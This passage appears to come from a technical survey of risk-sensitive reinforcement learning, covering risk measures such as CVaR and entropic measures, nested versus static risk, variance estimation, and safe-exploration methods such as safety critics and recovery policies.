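The worst case, the kinked line and the exponential utility all belong to a larger family from mathematical finance. A risk measure ρ turns a random outcome into a single number. In terms of value, where higher is better, two of its properties matter here:

- **Monotonicity:** if X is never worse than Y, then ρ(X) is at least ρ(Y).
- **Indifference to added constants:** ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. A certain bonus of 3 raises the value by exactly 3.

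Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a specified worst fraction of outcomes, has both properties. Subtracting the variance from the mean fails the first. A lottery that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20, while a certain 0 scores 0. An agent maximizing this score would therefore turn down the lottery even if the ticket were free.

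A nested risk measure applies ρ afresh at every step to everything that follows:

r₀ + γ ρ( r₁ + γ ρ( r₂ + … ) )

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) traces this form to the requirement that risk judgements be consistent over time. If two plans have the same cost today, and the agent is sure to judge the first no riskier than the second tomorrow, it should not judge the first riskier today. An earlier theorem by Ruszczyński shows that this requirement, together with a few basic conditions such as monotonicity, forces the nested form. Applying a risk measure once to the total return generally violates the requirement.

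Nesting also allows a Bellman operator:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ ρ( max_b Q(s′, b) )

The two properties are enough to prove that T is a contraction. Let V and W be the next-state values from two tables, and let d be the largest difference between them. Then V is never above W + d. By monotonicity, ρ(V) is at most ρ(W + d), which equals ρ(W) + d by indifference to constants. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so ρ(V) and ρ(W) differ by at most d. The risk measure is therefore a non-expansion, like the average, and T is a contraction for any discount factor below 1.

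The argument doesn't require the risk measure to be convex, that is, to favour diversification. In *Stochastic approximation for risk-aware Markov decision processes*, Huang and Haskell (2019) do assume convexity in their own contraction proof, because they write the risk measure as a worst case over probability distributions.

### Why one outcome is not enough

An agent that learns from experience can't apply this operator exactly, because it has only one next state per update. Suppose a designer wants the CVaR of the gamble at the worst 20%. Half of that 20% is losses of 10 and half is wins of 10, so the CVaR is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0.

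If the agent applies CVaR to each observed outcome and uses the result as the target, it learns the ordinary average, because the worst 20% of a single number is that number. The target is 10 after a win and −10 after a loss, so the estimate converges to 8, and the agent could not detect the mistake from its data. The same thing happens with any risk measure that leaves a guaranteed outcome unchanged.

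Surprise weighting avoids the problem because it compares each outcome with the current estimate, which contains information from earlier outcomes. CVaR allows something similar. Its value at the worst fraction q is the maximum, over all thresholds η, of

η − (1/q) × average of max(η − X, 0)

For the gamble with q = 0.2, a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 20 = 0, the correct value. A threshold of 0 gives −5, and a threshold of −10 gives −10. For any fixed threshold, the expression is an ordinary average, so the agent can learn it from single outcomes. A wrong threshold always makes the value too low, so the error is on the cautious side.

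Ruszczyński and Zhang point out that a designer can treat the threshold as part of the action. The agent then chooses pairs (a, η) and can learn each pair's entry from single next states. Choosing the best pair also chooses the best threshold. With 100 candidate thresholds, a table needs 100 times as many entries. Learning them takes no extra experience, though, because the threshold doesn't affect what happens, so the agent can update the entries for all 100 thresholds from the same step.

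### Estimating the risk in an inner loop

Huang and Haskell avoid the larger table by learning one threshold for each state and action. Their algorithm has an outer loop for the Q-values and an inner loop for the risk. In each outer round, the agent picks an action and keeps it for a fixed number of inner steps. At each inner step, it observes a next state, adjusts the threshold for the current state and action, and uses an average of recent thresholds to compute the target for the Q-value. The values of next states come from the table as it stood at the end of the previous round, so they stay fixed while the inner loop adjusts the thresholds.

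For CVaR with q = 0.2, the agent raises the threshold by a small step λ when an outcome is above it and lowers it by 4λ when an outcome is below it. These movements balance when a fifth of outcomes fall below the threshold. In the gamble, only a tenth of outcomes fall below any threshold between −10 and 10, so the threshold rises to 10, the correct value.

The method covers many other risk measures, including weighted mixtures of CVaRs and the mean combined with the average shortfall below the mean. Some of these need a second auxiliary number, and the agent then adjusts one number to minimise an average and the other to maximise it.

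Huang and Haskell prove that the estimates converge with probability one and bound the number of iterations this takes. If the outer step size shrinks as 1/n^0.8, the bound grows roughly as 1/ε^2.5, where ε is now the permitted error in the Q-values, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 6. They report that the algorithm converged at close to the speed of ordinary Q-learning in their numerical experiments.

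The analysis treats the next states in an inner loop as independent draws from the same distribution. This is natural with a simulator that can return to a state and retry the same action. A real agent moves to its next state after one step, and a designer may not want it to repeat an action many times just to measure its risk.

### Taking the worst of a few samples

Ruszczyński and Zhang change the risk measure to make it easier to estimate. In their mini-batch method, the agent draws N next states independently for the same state and action and uses the worst of their values in the target. They define the risk measure as the expected value of this worst result, so the target is unbiased even with N = 2. The designer can make the agent less cautious by mixing the worst value with the batch average.

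With batches of two, the worse outcome in the gamble is a loss with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the gamble is worth 6.2. With batches of five it is worth about 1.8, and with ten about −3.0. As the batch size N grows, the value approaches Heger's worst case. The batch size therefore sets the degree of caution, and a designer who increases it to get a more accurate estimate also changes what the agent estimates.

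Patel and Ruszczyński (2026) show in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* that, for every N above 1, the measure is a weighted mixture of CVaRs, with more weight on the extreme tail as N increases. For N = 2, it equals the mean minus half the average distance between two independent outcomes. In the gamble, that average distance is 3.6, so the measure equals 8 − 1.8 = 6.2. Economists have long used this average distance, called Gini's mean difference, to measure spread. Unlike the variance, it does not break monotonicity here.

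The method needs several next states sampled from the same state and action, so it too is mainly suited to simulators. With a small table, an agent could wait until it had taken the same action in the same state N times and use those results as a batch. In a continuous environment, though, it may never visit exactly the same state twice.

Ruszczyński and Zhang also study how fast such an agent learns. They consider episodes with a fixed number of steps H and describe each state and action by d features instead of a separate table entry. Their theorem bounds the regret, which is the total amount by which the agent does worse than the best policy during learning. Over K episodes, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order

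d^(3/2) × H × N^(H − 1) × √K

The regret per episode falls as 1/√K, as it does for many ordinary learning methods, but the factor N^(H − 1) grows exponentially with episode length. With N = 2, it is 512 for episodes of 10 steps and 524,288 for episodes of 20 steps. Each extra step doubles it, so the agent needs about four times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

A plausible reason for this factor is that the extra weight on bad outcomes multiplies across the nested steps. Taking the worst of N samples can make a rare bad outcome count almost N times as much as its probability warrants, so a sequence of H − 1 such outcomes can count almost N^(H − 1) times as much. The agent then has to estimate accurately what happens on paths it hardly ever sees. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so learning may be much faster in practice. Ruszczyński and Zhang illustrate the method on an assignment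 problem and on a repeated choice between risky options over a short horizon, where the exponential factor does little harm.

Patel and Ruszczyński tried the approach on a larger problem with a neural network. An underwater robot visits collection points, gathers random amounts of information and delivers them at transmission points. It may be destroyed at any step. The network decides only whether to collect more or go and transmit, and an exact search finds the route. They tested the trained policies in 300 new environments. The policies also worked on problem sizes not used in training.

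With batches of only two, the robot's bad results were less extreme, as measured by the average amount by which cost exceeded its mean. The mean itself also improved whenever the training simulator was inaccurate, which is more surprising because caution normally makes the average result worse. Patel and Ruszczyński explain that a risk measure of this kind is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary average under the worst of a set of alternative probabilities. In the gamble, an agent that trains with batches of two behaves as if losses had a probability of 19% instead of 10%. If the simulator uses 10% and the true figure is 19%, this agent has exactly the right value, and an ordinary agent is too optimistic. The explanation works only for simulators that understate the danger. If a simulator overstates it, extra caution should make the average result worse.

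### When variability and danger come apart

Geibel and Wysotzki object to the whole approach, arguing that variability isn't the same as danger. On their grid, they found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. They also give the example of a chemical plant that may explode. The return is the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate for it to also reflect the cost of an explosion, especially if people may be hurt.

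Their strongest evidence comes from the tank task, where an agent using Mihatsch and Neuneier's surprise weighting chose a constant outflow of 0.8 regardless of κ.

This is because the reward depends only on how far the chosen outflow is from 0.8, so this policy earns exactly 0 at every step. If the tank overflows, the episode ends and the error state also has value 0, so an overflow does not lower the agent's return. Once the agent has learned this policy, every TD error along the way is 0, and remains 0 when multiplied by 1 − κ or 1 + κ.

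No other risk measure would have done better with this reward, because the return can never be above 0. A guaranteed return of 0 is therefore the best possible result under any monotone risk measure that leaves guaranteed outcomes unchanged. Heger's worst-case agent would choose the same policy, as would one that used CVaR or mini-batches.

A defender of surprise weighting can answer that the test left out information the method needs. If the agent lost 100 points for an overflow, a policy that risked one would have variable returns, and κ would matter. In a single step with a 10% chance of overflow, the expected loss is 10 points, but with κ = 0.5 the agent would count it as 25. Geibel and Wysotzki's complaint that a penalty doesn't show the resulting risk still applies. Raising κ makes the agent more cautious, but the added caution is no easier to translate into a probability.

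The defender could instead leave the reward alone and apply the weighting to the risk table, where a failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0. The agent would then treat unexpectedly high values as the bad surprises. This makes the table respond to danger, but its entries are no longer probabilities of failure, and they may rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose one route fails immediately with probability 0.02. Another leads with probability 0.1 to a dangerous place, where the agent fails with probability 0.1. The second route is otherwise safe, so its true risk is 0.01. With κ = 0.5 and no discount, the first route gets an entry of about 0.058. The dangerous place gets an entry of 0.25, and weighting the step before it gives the second route an entry of 0.0625. The agent would take the first route, which is twice as likely to end in failure, because the weighting inflates the second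 route's risk at both steps.

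## Can the risk of the whole return be learned step by step?

A nested risk measure adjusts for risk again at every step, so its value can be far from the risk of the whole episode. A designer may care about an agent's return, its total reward over an episode, just as a fund manager who reports once a year cares about the year-end result. For a fixed policy, an agent can learn the variance of the return with two ordinary tables. Choosing actions to control the risk of the return is harder, because the best action usually depends on what has already happened.

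### Learning the variance of a fixed policy

Let J(s) be the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, and M(s) the expected square of that return, its second moment. The variance is M(s) − J(s)². If the agent receives r now and a return B′ from the next state, the total is r + γB′, and its square is r² + 2γrB′ + γ²B′². Taking averages gives two equations:

J(s) = E[ r + γ J(s′) ]

M(s) = E[ r² + 2γ r J(s′) + γ² M(s′) ]

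where E stands for the average over the reward and the next state. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas for the variance and higher moments of discounted returns. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the two equations to undiscounted episodes and turned them into TD updates.

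Suppose an episode has two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of a loss of 1, and no discounting. With one step left, the mean loss and the second moment are both 0.1, so the variance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. With two steps left, the second moment is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22 and the mean is 0.2, so the variance is 0.22 − 0.04 = 0.18.

The equation for J does not contain M, so the value table converges as usual, whatever happens to the table for M. Once the value table has converged, the term r² + 2γrJ(s′) in the equation for M acts as a fixed reward, and learning M is ordinary policy evaluation with a discount factor of γ².

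The agent doesn't have to wait for this. Suppose one exact round shrinks the errors in both tables by a factor of 0.9, but an error of 1 in J also adds up to 5 to the error in M. If we weight errors in J by 100 and errors in M by 1, a unit of error in J counts as 100 before the round and at most 90 + 5 = 95 after it, so the combined error shrinks by at least 5%. Tamar and colleagues use a weighting of this kind to prove that the joint operator is a contraction for any proper policy. Their TD method updates both estimates with the same step sizes and converges with probability one, even when the estimates are weighted sums of features instead of table entries.

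Subtracting J² from M has a practical drawback, because the result can be negative while the two estimates are still wrong. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, avoid the subtraction by learning the variance itself:

V(s) = E[ δ² + γ² V(s′) ]

Here δ is the TD error of the value table. The return differs from its expected value by δ plus γ times the same difference in the next state. When this sum is squared, the cross term averages to zero because the later difference has mean zero whatever happens in the present step. So the squared TD error takes the place of the reward. With one step left in the example, the TD error is 0.9 in size after a loss and 0.1 otherwise, so its average square is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

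For ordinary returns, this equation is equivalent to Sobel's formula. Sherstan and colleagues add a learning rule, a version for other TD targets, and a bound for when the value table is wrong. If the squared error in the value table and a related covariance term are both at most ε, the two sides of the equation differ by at most 3ε.

They compared the two methods on a chain of four states with random rewards, averaging 30 runs. With equal step sizes, the methods behaved similarly. When the value table learned ten times faster than the other table, the second-moment method initially produced variances well below zero, while the direct estimate approached the right value smoothly. The direct estimate can't become negative if it starts at zero and its step size is at most 1, because its targets are never negative.

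### Why choosing actions by variance breaks the recursion

Sobel gives an example in which a comparison of variances reverses. State 1 gives no reward, and state 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted return of 2 with a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can stay, move to state 2, or choose randomly between the two. "Always stay" and "always move" involve no randomness, so the return under either policy has a variance of 0 from both states.

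Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin once in state 1 and then follows one of these policies. Under "always move", its return is 1 or 0.5 depending on the coin, so the variance is 0.0625. Under "always stay", its return is 1 or 0, so the variance is 0.25. The two policies have the same variance in every state, but one step earlier their variances differ by a factor of four. The difference comes from the gap between the two states' mean returns, which a table of variances leaves out.

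Policy improvement relies on monotonicity, which means that if one way of continuing is at least as good as another from every next state, it is still at least as good when the same first action precedes both. Variance lacks this property, so an agent that picks the action with the lowest variance in each next state may raise the variance of the whole return.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows that the agent may also need to remember its past rewards. In the paper's example, the agent can stop with nothing, or it can play a round that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second payment of 0 or 1. The designer wants the highest mean return with zero variance. An agent that knows only its present state must stop at once, because it can't cancel the randomness of the first round. If the agent remembers the first payment,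 it can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its return is always 1.

This solution makes the agent turn down a free reward after a lucky round. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly high early rewards may even seek losses later to keep the variance small.

Adding the reward so far to the state supplies the missing memory. They prove that, if random choices are allowed, this information is as good as the full history. But the number of possible totals can be enormous, and the problem remains NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses an episode that ends immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise passes through n states. In each state, the agent must add or subtract a given whole number. The variance is 0 only if the sum is always 0, so finding such a policy means splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is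 known to be hard.

The problem is easier when variance is minimised only among policies that already have the highest mean. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that many researchers do this, which turns the task into another standard MDP. All these policies share the same table J, so in the equation for V the average of δ² after each action is fixed, and the agent can treat it as an ordinary cost. This is the lexicographic ordering from earlier, with the mean first and the variance second. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the earlier literature as having no efficient approach to the general trade-off over a fixed number of steps.

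### Static and nested CVaR

Unexpectedly high returns raise variance just as low ones do, so a designer may prefer CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes. A static risk measure is applied once, to the whole return, and can give a very different value for the same episode than a nested one, which is applied at every step.

In the earlier example of two independent steps, each with a loss of 1 at probability 0.1, nested CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is calculated backwards from the last step. The worst 10% of that step's outcomes are all losses, so it counts as a certain loss of 1. Adding the first step gives a total loss of 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, so the nested CVaR is 2.

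Static CVaR looks at the total loss, which is 2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81. The worst 10% contains all of the double losses and half of the single ones:

(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.1

The gap widens in longer episodes. With ten such steps, static CVaR is about 2.8, but nested CVaR is 10, the result of ten losses in a row, which happens once in ten billion episodes.

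Static CVaR is closer to what most people mean by "the worst 10% of episodes". Its weakness is time inconsistency, which nested measures avoid. The plan that is best at the start may no longer look best later. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-round game. In each round, the agent either pays 5 or takes a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1.

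The gamble in the last round, judged alone, has a CVaR of −10 at the worst 10%, so paying 5 is better. Over the whole game, gambling twice gives −20 with probability 0.01, 90 with probability 0.18 and 200 with probability 0.81. Its CVaR is (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79. Zhou and colleagues report 7.9, apparently because they left out the final division, but the ranking is the same. Paying twice has a CVaR of −10, and gambling only once has a CVaR of −15. The best plan is therefore to gamble in both rounds, even after losing the first. An agent that recalculates CVaR on reaching the last round will pay instead.

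### Carrying a threshold through the episode

An agent can learn the static version by using the formula for CVaR as a maximum over thresholds η. For a fixed η, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its return falls short of η. This shortfall depends on the whole return, but the agent can track it by adding one number to the state, the amount y that it still needs to reach the threshold. The agent starts with y = η and subtracts each reward as it arrives. At the end of the episode, it receives a penalty of y if y is positive and no penalty otherwise.

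In the game, the best threshold is 90. After losing the first gamble, the agent still needs 100. Paying 5 would leave a shortfall of 105. Gambling leaves an average shortfall of 11, since it leaves none with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1. The agent therefore gambles, as the best plan requires. After winning the first gamble, it has passed the threshold by 10, so neither action can leave a shortfall. The average shortfall over the game is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, and 90 − 1.1 / 0.1 gives the correct value of 79.

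With y in the state, each threshold gives an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning applies if y takes finitely many values. The designer compares the results for different thresholds only once, at the start, whereas in the nested version the agent picks a new threshold at every step. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute this use of accumulated reward to Bäuerle and Ott (2011), among others, and note that researchers have considered it inefficient because y is continuous and can take a wide range of values.

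### A decomposition that fails

Many researchers instead add a risk level to the state, a number between 0 and 1 that sets what fraction of the outcomes counts, by probability. At a risk level of 0.5, for example, an imagined opponent picks the half of the probability with the lowest average return. The opponent first divides this half among the next states, which gives each of them its own risk level. For a fixed policy, this calculation gives the exact static CVaR.

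Chow and colleagues (2015) used the same calculation to choose actions, taking the best action in each state for each risk level. Hau and colleagues show that the result can be wrong, no matter how finely the designer divides the risk levels.

In their example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the designer cares about the worst 50% of outcomes. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. With the certain 0, the worst half averages 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of all the losses and some of the 10s, and averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

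The decomposition gives 4. If the opponent takes its whole half from state 1, all of that state's outcomes count, so the gamble is worth its plain average of 40 and the method chooses it. If the opponent takes less from state 1, the method can choose the certain 0 instead. The opponent does best by taking 60% of its half from state 1, where both actions are then worth 0. The other 40% comes from state 2 and contributes 4.

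No real policy achieves this, because an agent can't change its action in response to how the opponent later weights the outcomes. The decomposition swaps the order of the agent's maximum and the opponent's minimum, which can only raise the value, so any error understates the risk.

Hau and colleagues find that several later papers relied on the faulty result, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the method works for fixed policies. A similar decomposition works for value at risk, the quantile that marks the edge of the worst outcomes, because its formula has a maximum over risk levels instead of the minimum, and two maxima can be taken in either order. Methods that keep the accumulated reward in the state also avoid this problem.

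### Why the entropic measure needs no extra state

For an exponential, or entropic, risk measure, the static and nested versions agree when there is no discount. It turns a random return X into

−(1/θ) log E[ e^(−θX) ]

with θ setting the degree of caution as before. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the agent can apply the measure to the later rewards first and then to the present step without changing the result. With θ = 1, each step in the example with two possible losses counts as a loss of about 0.159, and both together count as about 0.317 by either calculation.

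The static and nested measures no longer agree when returns are discounted. Measuring a later return multiplied by γ with θ gives the same result as measuring the original return with θγ and then multiplying by γ, so the static measure would need a smaller θ at each step. The exponential rule of Shen and colleagues keeps θ constant and therefore learns the nested version. Without a discount it would learn the static version too, but their theorem requires a discount factor below 1.

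*Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for the undiscounted case. Its update is the same exponential rule, apart from a constant factor. The proof assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode, as in the theory of stochastic shortest paths, but this assumption doesn't guarantee finite values for the entropic measure. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the process ends after each step with probability 1/2. The average total reward is −2. The entropic value is about −3.1 with θ = 0.5, but it is minus infinity for θ above about 0.69, because the exponential weight on a long episode grows faster than the episode's probability shrinks.

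Without a discount, the operator may not be a contraction, so the proof uses three other properties: the operator is monotone, adding a constant to every entry changes the result by at most that constant, and there is only one fixed point. If a table starts above the fixed point by the same amount g everywhere, applying the operator can't raise any entry, so repeated applications produce a decreasing sequence. A table that starts g below produces an increasing one. Both sequences must converge to the only fixed point. A table that starts between them stays between them, so it converges to the same point. Uniqueness matters because the harmless waiting loop from the discussion of failure probabilities has several solutions, and the iteration could stop at any of them.

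The noisy version also needs bounds on the TD errors to control the slope of the exponential, as in the theorem of Shen and colleagues. If a TD error leaves the permitted range, the algorithm stops evaluating that θ and returns minus infinity. Su and colleagues assume in their theorem that this never happens, but a designer can't check that in advance. They estimate the range with a heuristic that needs its own learning run, and admit that a bad sequence of random outcomes can look like a truly infinite value.

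They extend the method to entropic value at risk (EVaR), which chooses θ from a stated risk level q:

EVaR = maximum over θ of [ entropic value at θ − (1/θ) log(1/q) ]

EVaR isn't consistent over time, but the agent can use the same experience to learn a table for each of a finite set of θ values, then pick the best at the end. The order of maximizing over θ and over policies doesn't matter, so the error that Hau and colleagues found for CVaR does not arise. For the two possible losses and the worst 10%, EVaR is about 1.48, between the static CVaR of 1.1 and the nested CVaR of 2. A designer who accepts more caution than static CVaR can avoid tracking accumulated reward.

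On two small problems, a cliff walk and a gambling game, the learned EVaR at a level of 0.2 matched the value from a linear programme after about 20,000 samples. In simulations of the cliff walk, the policy for level 0.2 had a mean return of 1.92 and only positive returns, while the policy for the less cautious level of 0.6 had a mean of −0.074. EVaR can never exceed the mean, so the 0.6 policy's EVaR must be negative. The 0.2 policy would score higher even at level 0.6, because all its returns were positive. Either the reported numbers contain a mistake or the agent failed to learn the best policy at 0.6. The convergence plots cover only level 0.2, so they can't show which.

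### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, often as a list of quantiles. The agent can compute the variance, CVaR or any other static risk measure from this list.

For a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman operator takes the return distribution in the next state, multiplies every outcome by γ and adds the reward. Researchers compare distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Adding the same reward to two distributions leaves the distance unchanged, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The operator is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly converges to the true distribution.

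This result is weaker when the agent also chooses its actions. If it always picks the action with the highest mean, the means converge as in ordinary Q-learning, but the distributions may not. This is because two actions can have equal means but very different spreads, and a tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent from one to the other.

Many risk-sensitive methods pick the action whose return distribution has the best CVaR. Zhou and colleagues prove that this does not always find the policy with the best static CVaR. In their game, the operator picks "pay" in the last round. In the first round, it therefore compares gambling then paying, valued at −15, with paying twice, valued at −10, and picks "pay" again. The result is −10, although the optimum is 79.

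Zhou and colleagues describe this as a failure to converge, but in the game the operator does converge, to the wrong policy. They are right that it isn't a contraction in CVaR, as the same numbers show. Suppose one table gives the last round a certain −10 and another gives it the gamble. Both have a CVaR of −10, so the difference between them is 0 by this measure. With a gamble before each, the CVaRs become −20 and 79. One round turns a difference of 0 into 99 because CVaR alone leaves out the good outcomes that can offset an earlier loss.

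Their remedy, Trajectory Q-Learning, learns a return distribution for each history of states and actions, including the rewards already received. They prove that evaluating a fixed policy this way is a contraction, and that policy iteration reaches the optimum for a broad family of risk measures. But the number of histories can grow exponentially with episode length. For CVaR alone, the threshold method needs only one extra number.

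### A contraction claim for a different operator

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) claim in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* that a risk-sensitive distributional operator is a contraction. Both this claim and the apparently contradictory result from Zhou and colleagues could be true, because the operators differ in two ways. The operator in the 2025 theorem draws the next action from a fixed policy instead of choosing the one with the lowest risk, and evaluating a fixed policy can converge even when greedy choices lead to the wrong policy. It also reduces the distribution of future safety costs to a single risk value at every step, so it resembles a nested measure, whereas Zhou and colleagues pass back the whole distribution and aim for the best static risk.

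But the 2025 proof has its own gap. It assumes that the risk measure never enlarges the average distance between two cost distributions, and CVaR can. For example, a cost that is always 0 and one that is 1 in 10% of cases are 0.1 apart on average, but their CVaRs at the worst 10% are 0 and 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Enwerem and colleagues use, one round can therefore multiply the distance by 9.9. Measuring distance as the largest difference between matching quantiles repairs the argument, because CVaR never enlarges that difference. The operator is then a contraction for any discount factor below 1, given the proof's other assumption that future safety costs vary no faster than the total costs they are computed from.

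Even the repaired theorem would not apply to their algorithm, because the algorithm's learning target uses the action with the lowest mean cost in the next state, and risk enters through a separate penalty in the neural network's loss function. In simulated navigation, the robot reached 448 goals with the CVaR penalty, 329 with a mean-cost penalty and 239 with no penalty. The average cost of safety violations was 0.05 both with the CVaR penalty and with no penalty, so the experiment shows better navigation but no clear gain in safety.

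## Must an agent fail in order to learn what is dangerous?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to keep updating every entry in the table. The agent must therefore take dangerous actions repeatedly, and will sometimes fail. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) point out that this may be reasonable in a virtual environment, where the agent can always restart, but unreasonable for an expensive robot or one that works near people.

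### How many failures an estimate takes

Suppose an action fails immediately with probability p, and the agent estimates p from n independent trials. The standard error, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(pn)). For a risk of 1 in 1,000, reducing this to 10% takes about 100,000 trials, which include about 100 failures. A rarer risk takes more trials but about the same number of failures. Halving the error to 5% takes about 400 failures.

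Checking that a risk is below a limit can take fewer trials than measuring it. An action that fails 1 time in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing, so 3,000 trials with no failures are good evidence that the risk is lower. But an action with a risk just under the limit would probably fail at least once in that many trials, so this test accepts only actions that are much safer than required.

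Temporal-difference learning also reduces the number of failures, because it reuses the risk estimate for a state in the estimates for every action that leads there. Suppose 50 actions can lead to the same icy bend, where the agent crashes 1 time in 100. Learning the risk of each action separately would take about 100 crashes per action, or 5,000 in all. With a risk table, the agent can estimate the bend's danger from about 100 crashes, and then only has to learn how often each action leads there. Even 100 crashes may be too many for one physical robot.

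### Failing in a simulator or an earlier task

In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the agent first practises where it can fail safely, such as in a simulator or on a robot that moves slowly. This practice trains a safety critic, here a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of failure. The agent then learns a new task, taking only actions whose estimated risk is below a set limit.

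The critic's training data matters because the agent behaves almost randomly early in practice, so even a careful step often comes just before a reckless one. A critic trained on all of this experience would rate the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on recent episodes in which the critic has already filtered the actions. The critic's risk estimates and the agent's behaviour then depend on each other, as they do in any risk table that follows the agent's policy.

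They tested the method on simulated navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand that manipulates an object. They report substantially fewer falls and drops on the new tasks than with earlier methods, and faster learning. However, the critic's estimates reflect only the dangers that occurred in practice, so they may be far too low if the practice floor was dry and the new one is wet.

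### Recorded failures and a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trained the critic on recorded failures before the new task. The recordings can come from a person who demonstrates violations under controlled conditions, or from the robot's earlier work. They don't have to show how to do the task.

The agent has a task policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy that minimises the critic's risk estimate. When that estimate exceeds the limit for an action the task policy proposes, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy then learns as if its proposed action had led to the outcome, which is equivalent to learning in an environment with different dynamics.

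Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks and tested it on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. They report that it traded off violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on the robot.

Later work found that the recovery policy can be unreliable. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that a learned recovery policy succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 97% to 100% on two other robots. At an 80% success rate, an agent has about an 11% chance of surviving ten dangerous moments in a row. In ten runs on Ant, the adapted version of Recovery RL, another recovery method and an agent without recovery all failed to reach the target reward of 2,250. They earned at most 259 and fell 38,000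 to 55,000 times. The paper's new method reached the target in every run, with about a tenth as many falls as the recovery methods. The paper's explanation is that an agent that relies on recovery keeps returning to dangerous states and never learns to avoid them. The recovery success rates come from one run per robot, so they are less certain than the difference in falls.

Recorded data can also leave out relevant actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns from the experience of a cautious policy. In a task with a bag on a table, such a policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic has almost no data about dragging it, even though it will have to judge this kind of action when the robot does its job.

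### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter goal of training without visiting any unsafe state. The agent collects its data with a behaviour policy assumed to stay within a safe set of states. A designer can build this policy from an existing controller or fit it to a recording of safe behaviour. The policy can be far from optimal, but it must be random enough to explore the safe set.

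The agent never sees a failure, so it can't learn a risk table. The danger is that it overestimates the value of an action it has never tried. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with

λ ln Σ π_b(b | s′) exp( Q(s′, b) / λ )

where the sum runs over the actions b and π_b is the behaviour policy, mixed with a little uniform randomness so that no probability is zero. The formula is the result of maximising the average Q-value minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

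Suppose the behaviour policy has a 0.995 probability of taking a familiar action worth 1, and a 0.005 probability of taking an untried action whose value is mistakenly estimated at 3. The ordinary maximum is 3. With λ = 1 the formula gives about 1.03, so the mistake hardly spreads. With λ = 0.1 it gives about 2.47, and the policy derived from the table would take the untried action almost every time. The protection therefore depends on how large λ is relative to the errors.

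The formula is monotone and translation-invariant for any λ, so the Bellman operator is a contraction for the same reason as with nested risk measures. Lim and colleagues prove that the operator has a unique fixed point, but they leave out the convergence proof for the learning rule.

On the FrozenLake grid, both the new method and ordinary Q-learning became better than the behaviour policy that supplied their data, and the new method learned faster and more steadily. The entries for falling into a hole stayed at their starting value of 0, which happens to be correct because a fall in this game also earns 0. If every step earned -1 instead, an entry left at 0 would make an unseen action look better than any known one.

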